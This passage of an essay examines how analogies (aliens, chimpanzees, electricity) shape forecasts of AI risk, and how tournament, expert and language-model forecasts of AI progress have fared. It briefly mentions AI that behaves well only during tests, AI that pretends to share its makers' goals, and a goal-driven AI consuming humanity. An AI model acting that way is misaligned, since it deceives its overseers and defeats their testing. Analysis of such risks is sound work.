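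Even that count would be little evidence of whether comparisons shape forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why guests argue as they do, and they warn that what people say need not match the private reasoning behind their opinions. Their method may even hide a mismatch, because it fills gaps in speakers' arguments on the assumption that speakers intend to be coherent. A guest who thought of a comparison after reaching a conclusion would end up with the same chain of argument as one whom the comparison had persuaded.

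### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Podcast guests use only a fraction of the comparisons in circulation. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, collected 55 in the literature review *AI is Like…* (2023). They cover what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, a parrot), how people relate to it (a slave, an animal), what they use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). The review doesn't record how often people use each one, and some entries, such as "generator of legal uncertainty", are plain descriptions that hardly count as comparisons.

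Maas is mainly interested in what each comparison leads lawmakers and courts to notice. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a sophisticated collage tool, which suggests that it copies their work. Others have compared the same software to an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which suggests that it studies the work without copying it. A court that accepted either comparison would be close to deciding the case.

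Every popular comparison matches AI in some ways and fails in others.

| Comparison | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | AI may think in ways unlike ours | People build AI and train it on human language |
| The human brain | Many simple connected units learn from experience | Brains don't seem to learn by the method used for AI |
| Climate change | Each country gains by leaving costly precautions to others | The climate changes over decades, AI within a few years |
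| Electricity | Almost every industry can use it | Electric current has no goals |
| The Industrial Revolution | Owners and workers compete for the gains | Its machines mostly replaced muscle power |
| Nuclear fission | A chain reaction resembles AI that improves itself | Governments built the first bombs, but companies lead in AI |

How much a comparison's failure matters depends on the question. The speed of climate change matters a great deal to how long countries have to reach an agreement on AI, but is irrelevant to whether they will cooperate when each would rather leave the burden to others. Similarly, nobody uses a second power station to check the first one's electricity, whereas a patient might sensibly ask a second AI model about a diagnosis. That difference affects how people should use AI but doesn't help predict how fast they will adopt it.

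### Whether to give up comparisons

Some people would rather drop most of these comparisons. Barak distrusts any article which argues that AI will certainly do something because it is "just like" something else, and recommends saying only that a particular aspect of AI is like a particular thing. His best example is the "stochastic parrot", a description of language models as systems that string words together without reference to their meaning. The description fits how the models are trained, because they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was only slightly better at this than a smaller version, giving the correct token a probability of about 17.7%, compared with 14%. But it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller version, an improvement that anyone who relied on the parrot comparison would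 have missed.

Barak objects that treating AI as a new species generalises too far. He has no doubt that some AI will eventually resemble an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most strong AIs will. His objection weakens the comparison as a description of AI in general, but a few such systems might still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Another complaint is that people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. Ajeya Cotra once likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming when young and tear off your face as an adult. A critic asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a well-treated creature can turn out dangerous, but it doesn't show that this is likely. To support a probability, the critic argued, one would have to look for all the relevant cases, including the ones that spoil the picture.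 (Cotra said she had heard the comparison on a podcast about art, so her profession doesn't explain it any more than Amodei's explains his use of *Contact*.)

The critic preferred direct arguments about AI and offered a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends as an example of a different picture, in which companies shape AIs to fill human roles and the AIs gradually fit into society. One reader replied that this was an indirect form of reasoning by analogy. Calling an extrapolation straightforward assumes that the future will resemble the recent past, but it doesn't name the past cases that justify the assumption. When a comparison is explicit, other people can at least see what the speaker is relying on and say where it fails.

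Barak's essay supports this reply. He finds it implausible that a highly intelligent AI would turn all of humanity's atoms into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a single goal. He writes that this would be like burning all the fossil fuels in the earth for energy, and that AIs will be smarter than that. Because he states the comparison, a reader can object that people have understood the dangers of fossil fuels for decades and still burn them in enormous quantities.

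Maas suggests asking what each comparison brings out, what it hides and what else the speaker could have chosen, but doesn't try to pick the best one. LeCun's turbojet comparison, for example, brings out the value of repeated testing but hides the possibility that an AI might behave well only during tests. Another reader of the critic's essay proposed that anyone who uses a comparison should also give a rival one and explain where between the two they think AI lies. Someone who compares AI to a chimpanzee would then have to explain why it isn't more like a golden retriever.

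## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Nothing has happened yet that would disprove a comparison of AI to a chimpanzee or a golden retriever, but anyone can check a forecast of test scores or prices once its date has passed. Enough of those dates have now passed to show how some of the starting points behind risk estimates have worked on smaller questions.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

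In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that then occurred. These include results on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

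| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, but superforecasters gave each one less than half the probability that experts did. The ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' measures how strongly each result favours the experts, and it ranges from 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the Olympiad. Multiplying the four ratios would greatly overstate the combined evidence, at about 65 to 1, because the same improvements in language models were behind all four results, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

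An assumption of slow change probably contributed to the error. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over five years, spending rises by about 60% if it grows 10% a year, and more than tenfold if it grows 60% a year. But the experts' range was 5.7% to 19.5%, almost as low as the superforecasters', so this assumption can't be the main reason the two groups differed.

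Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters had expected less progress than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

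Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The sceptics' belief that the world usually changes slowly is therefore a good default for a mixed list of questions, but it doesn't help anyone pick out exceptions such as AI test scores.

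Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. A year later, the actual scores were in the far right tail of the forecasters' predictions. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to had also expected scores that were too low. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved but superforecasters were still underestimating progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). This is mild evidence that people who work in a field correct a bad starting point faster than outsiders do, even if they also begin with one.

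### Eighteen months of forecasts

In a more recent review covering the 18 months to October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

One of his examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most other members of the LEAP panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous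 open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been much more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. So people who expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have so far been right about the economy, even where they were badly wrong about what AI could do.

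Todd's method is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, many of them his own, and he judged several before their deadlines at the end of 2026. He suggests that his early misses had a common cause. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other people did the same, their underestimates are again closer to a single shared surprise than to many independent ones.

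The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger gives company leaders a much worse grade. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows what it calls the loudest public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September had missed. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months, and the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

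Some of the most worried forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development they expected in 12 months would take 16. They were grading their own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd gives for the same scenario also comes from their project's blog.

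### From capability to catastrophe

Some people now put more trust in the community that was predicting transformative AI and its dangers more than a decade ago. The journalist Matthews says he does in *The AI people have been right a lot*, though he calls trusting them a blunt heuristic. He particularly praises the judgement of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford.

Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth in a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10% if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people. As a group, the respondents forecast test scores well. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Months later,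 most LEAP panelists still expected a score below 32% at the end of 2026.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected the annual revenue of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected about three times as much public concern about technology as pollsters found. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of its models to "high", which it did. Although the group was worried about AI, it underestimated the danger on this question, one of the few about danger that have been resolved.

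A good forecast of AI's abilities helps with only a small part of the argument about catastrophe. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, it mainly informs p₁, the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives. It helps little in estimating whether such AI would take over or what goals it would have. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising that alone to 100% would increase their median risk estimate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

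Being wrong about the speed of progress matters more. The LEAP experts' risk estimates for 2100 were five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so a sceptic who stops expecting slow progress might raise their estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. That is still far below the 25% that the concerned camp started with.

Matthews's argument could justify a larger change, because it is about whose judgement to trust. If someone gives the concerned camp a 1% chance of being right and the sceptics 99%, and uses those weights to average their estimates of 25% and 0.1%, the result is 0.35%. If the capability forecasts favour the concerned camp by four to one, its chance of being right rises to about 4%, and the average triples to 1.1%. Someone who trusted the camps equally would go from about 13% to 20%. These calculations assume that being right about test scores is equally good evidence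 of being right about catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

The tournament gives some evidence on this assumption but doesn't support it. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast AI benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later (p = 0.39).

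Neither result rules out a connection. The tournament's accuracy scores include questions on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) warns that skill in one field may not carry over to another. A fairer test would compare accuracy on AI questions alone with estimates of AI risk, but four benchmark results that moved together are too few for that. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also notes that participants agreed far more about AI's near future than about its risks, so short-term results can do little to distinguish participants who were more worried about AI from those who were less worried.

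More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether an election will happen before a ceasefire. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. These systems typically search for news, break a question into smaller ones and combine several models' answers.

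On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and unmodified language models a little over 61 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Harford notes that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. But a direct contest gave much the same result. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

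These systems are not fully independent of human opinion. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price before they answer. *The copier line* calculates that 437 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than they would have by copying that price.

AI systems, like humans, have also been weak at forecasting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Extrapolating a trend worked better in at least one case. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extrapolated the trend in models' forecasting accuracy and concluded that they could match superforecasters in about a year, which they did in about nine months.

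### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by language models. It reports the median answer of the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch, the four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. An event that kills a tenth of humanity counts as an AI catastrophe if AI is the proximate cause.

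The models' medians on 10 September appear below beside those of the LEAP experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not reported |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models' probability estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 are about three times as high as the experts'. The models' estimates also differ from one another, with Opus 5 at 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5%.

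The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts of how the risk depends on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when the forecasts assumed that the best AI in March 2027 would be unusually capable (at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast). That figure deserves less trust than the others. Alexander writes that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones.

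Language models' parity with people on ordinary questions does not make the main figures reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about very unlikely events applies to models as much as to people, although a model that can answer thousands of questions a day would build up a record faster.

### Forecasting without a career or a family

A language model has never supervised a bank or brought up a child, so it has no personal reference class in the usual sense. But it learned from text by people who have done such things, including some who compare AI to gorillas, electricity and Y2K. Even if no single person's experience shaped it much, it could have absorbed the comparisons people write about most.

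There is little direct evidence for or against the idea that language models inherit their starting points. The AI software company Opper published a language model's answer that put the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI at 18%. The answer cited instrumental convergence, AI that rapidly improves itself, and AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals. These are standard arguments from AI safety writing, which fits the idea of inherited starting points. But this is one answer from one model, and a person who had weighed all the evidence and found those arguments convincing might have written the same thing.

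The forecasts of AI progress are similarly ambiguous. Human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved. The models may have absorbed people's expectation of slow change, or both groups may have drawn the same reasonable but mistaken conclusion from the same evidence.

The dashboard's four models give estimates for 2050 that differ by a factor of five, whereas the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of 20,000. We would expect the models to agree more closely if varied careers and families push people's estimates apart, since models have neither. However, all four come from OpenAI or Anthropic and presumably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias rather than a lack of bias.

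An AI model's forecast still depends on its starting point, as an example about colds shows. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from another system and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. The first system's answer listed the conditions that would all have to be met and cited fifty years of failed attempts at a vaccine. Sceptics about AI risk list the conditions required for extinction, while the concerned camp lists those required for survival. A model asked about AI catastrophe could produce either list, and its lack of a career doesn't determine which.

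Researchers could test this more easily on models than on people. To test the effect link, they could ask the same model the same question a thousand times, with a passage about mammoths in half the prompts and one about aeroplanes in the other half, and compare the estimates. To test something like the selection link, with training text standing in for life experience, they could train two small models on the same text, except with all discussion of AI risk removed from one copy, and compare the examples each model uses when asked about AI. People might still respond differently, since they already have an opinion before they read the passage and may want to keep it.
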